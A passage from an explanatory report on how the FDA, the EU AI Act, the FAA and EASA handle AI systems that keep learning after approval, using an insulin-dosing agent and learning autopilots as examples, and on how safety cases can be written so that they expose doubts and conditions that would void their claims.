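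| The same retraining, judged by finger-prick readings because the planned sensor data are missing | Yes | The method departs from the protocol |
| Adapting the agent to a faster-acting insulin that the plan does not mention | Yes | Every dose would have a different effect |
| Letting the agent retrain itself every night | Depends on the plan | The FDA would weigh the risks and the limits on automatic changes |
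| Giving doses without a doctor's approval | Yes | The device would have a different use |

The pass criteria are harder to write for this agent than for most of the FDA's examples. When software checks X-rays for a misplaced feeding tube, every image has a right answer, so the maker can test a new version on stored images. Testing each update of the insulin agent on stored records would bring back the problems of off-policy evaluation, so the plan should also require a silent trial and a small supervised release, with a separate limit on severe hypoglycaemia.

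The guidance is not binding, and makers can propose another approach. But if a maker departs from an approved plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could have it seized.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose.

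Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. An insulin agent could therefore adjust its doses within documented limits. This exemption would not cover a change that let the agent treat patients without a doctor's approval, because that would change its purpose.

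When a system keeps learning, Article 15 also requires its provider to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. The Act's rules on training data, as quoted in slides from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, likewise require providers to look for harmful biases "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

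An insulin agent would create such a loop by retraining on records of its own doses. An agent retrained once a year can create the same loop more slowly, although the passage in Article 15 refers only to systems that continue to learn. One remedy is random variation like that in HeartSteps, limited to doses that doctors consider equally safe.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by a Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates:

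- **2 December 2027** for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as employment and critical infrastructure.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that EU product safety laws already cover. National Law Review includes medical devices in this group, so this is the likely date for an insulin agent.

Until then, the EU's medical device rules still apply to such an agent. A transitional rule in the Act also exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, so a major update could bring an older agent under the Act.

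### Models that learn in flight

Aviation regulators pay attention to when a model learns. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in use, from learning AI, which changes during operation. The agents that flew the X-62A test aircraft were learned AI, because engineers retrained them between flights rather than during them. An agent that learned in flight could, by the time it landed, differ from the version that testers had approved.

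In Europe, the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning proposes "learning assurance", in which developers show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works on new data. This suits a model whose training ends before approval, but it is much harder to apply to one that changes in flight, because its learning process is never complete.

The second issue of EASA's guidance leaves reinforcement learning for a later update. Even for supervised learning, EASA would not at first accept components at the two most critical assurance levels, which cover failures that could destroy an aircraft or seriously injure people on board.

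EASA (2026) then proposed a third issue, which covers reinforcement learning and operations without a person present, and took comments until 12 August. The unofficial summary *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) describes a provision for "shadow operations", in which makers would gather data from real service, much as hospitals do in a silent trial. The proposal would also lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that is shown to make flying safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures. That exception matters because an agent could prevent many minor incidents and still cause a rare crash.

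Concept papers are not binding, but EASA can draw on them when it reviews individual projects. EASA published its first formal rule proposal on AI in November 2025, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency expects to extend the proposal to reinforcement learning later. The maker of a learning autopilot therefore has draft guidance but no settled European rule.

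### Arguments written to persuade

Companies usually write safety cases to win approval, which gives them a reason to collect favourable evidence and stop looking once they have enough. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway.

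Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, warn that safety cases "may reinforce bias by affirming claims". Their alternative, SAFE-RL, replaces the claims with 17 questions that developers must answer with evidence. They asked three engineers to apply it to their own projects. One, who was working on drone routes, admitted having no complete answer when asked whether the system could detect situations unlike those it was trained on, and assumed the drone would already have some form of anomaly detection. The question exposed a gap that a confident claim might have hidden, but someone still has to withhold approval until the engineer fills it.

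Independent reviewers should do this, as the separate verification team does in AMLAS-RL. Reviewers need access to the code and raw results, and the developer should not be able to replace them if it dislikes their findings.

Writers of a safety case can also record the strongest reason to doubt each claim and the conditions that would void the claim. The table does this for the Shanghai agent, using the results of Wang and colleagues.

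| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | The claim is void if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised doses rarely cause severe hypoglycaemia | No cases in 16 patients | The true rate could be as high as 17% | The agent's dose causes a severe case |
| Doctors catch bad doses | They rejected about 10% of recommendations | Nobody counted the bad doses they accepted | Doctors stop checking every dose |
| The training data suit the ward's patients | Records of 12,981 patients | 92% were Han Chinese, and all ate hospital meals | The ward changes its insulin or admits very different patients |

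Written this way, the case supports a larger supervised trial but not routine use. Listing only the claims and the evidence would make it look much stronger without changing the facts.

A voiding condition works only if someone can detect it and has the authority to act. If a drone's safety case covers winds up to 4.5 m/s, the drone needs a reliable wind measurement and a rule for landing when the wind exceeds that limit. If a hospital's safety case becomes void, its doctors have to go back to setting doses themselves the same day, so they need enough regular practice at doing this without the agent.
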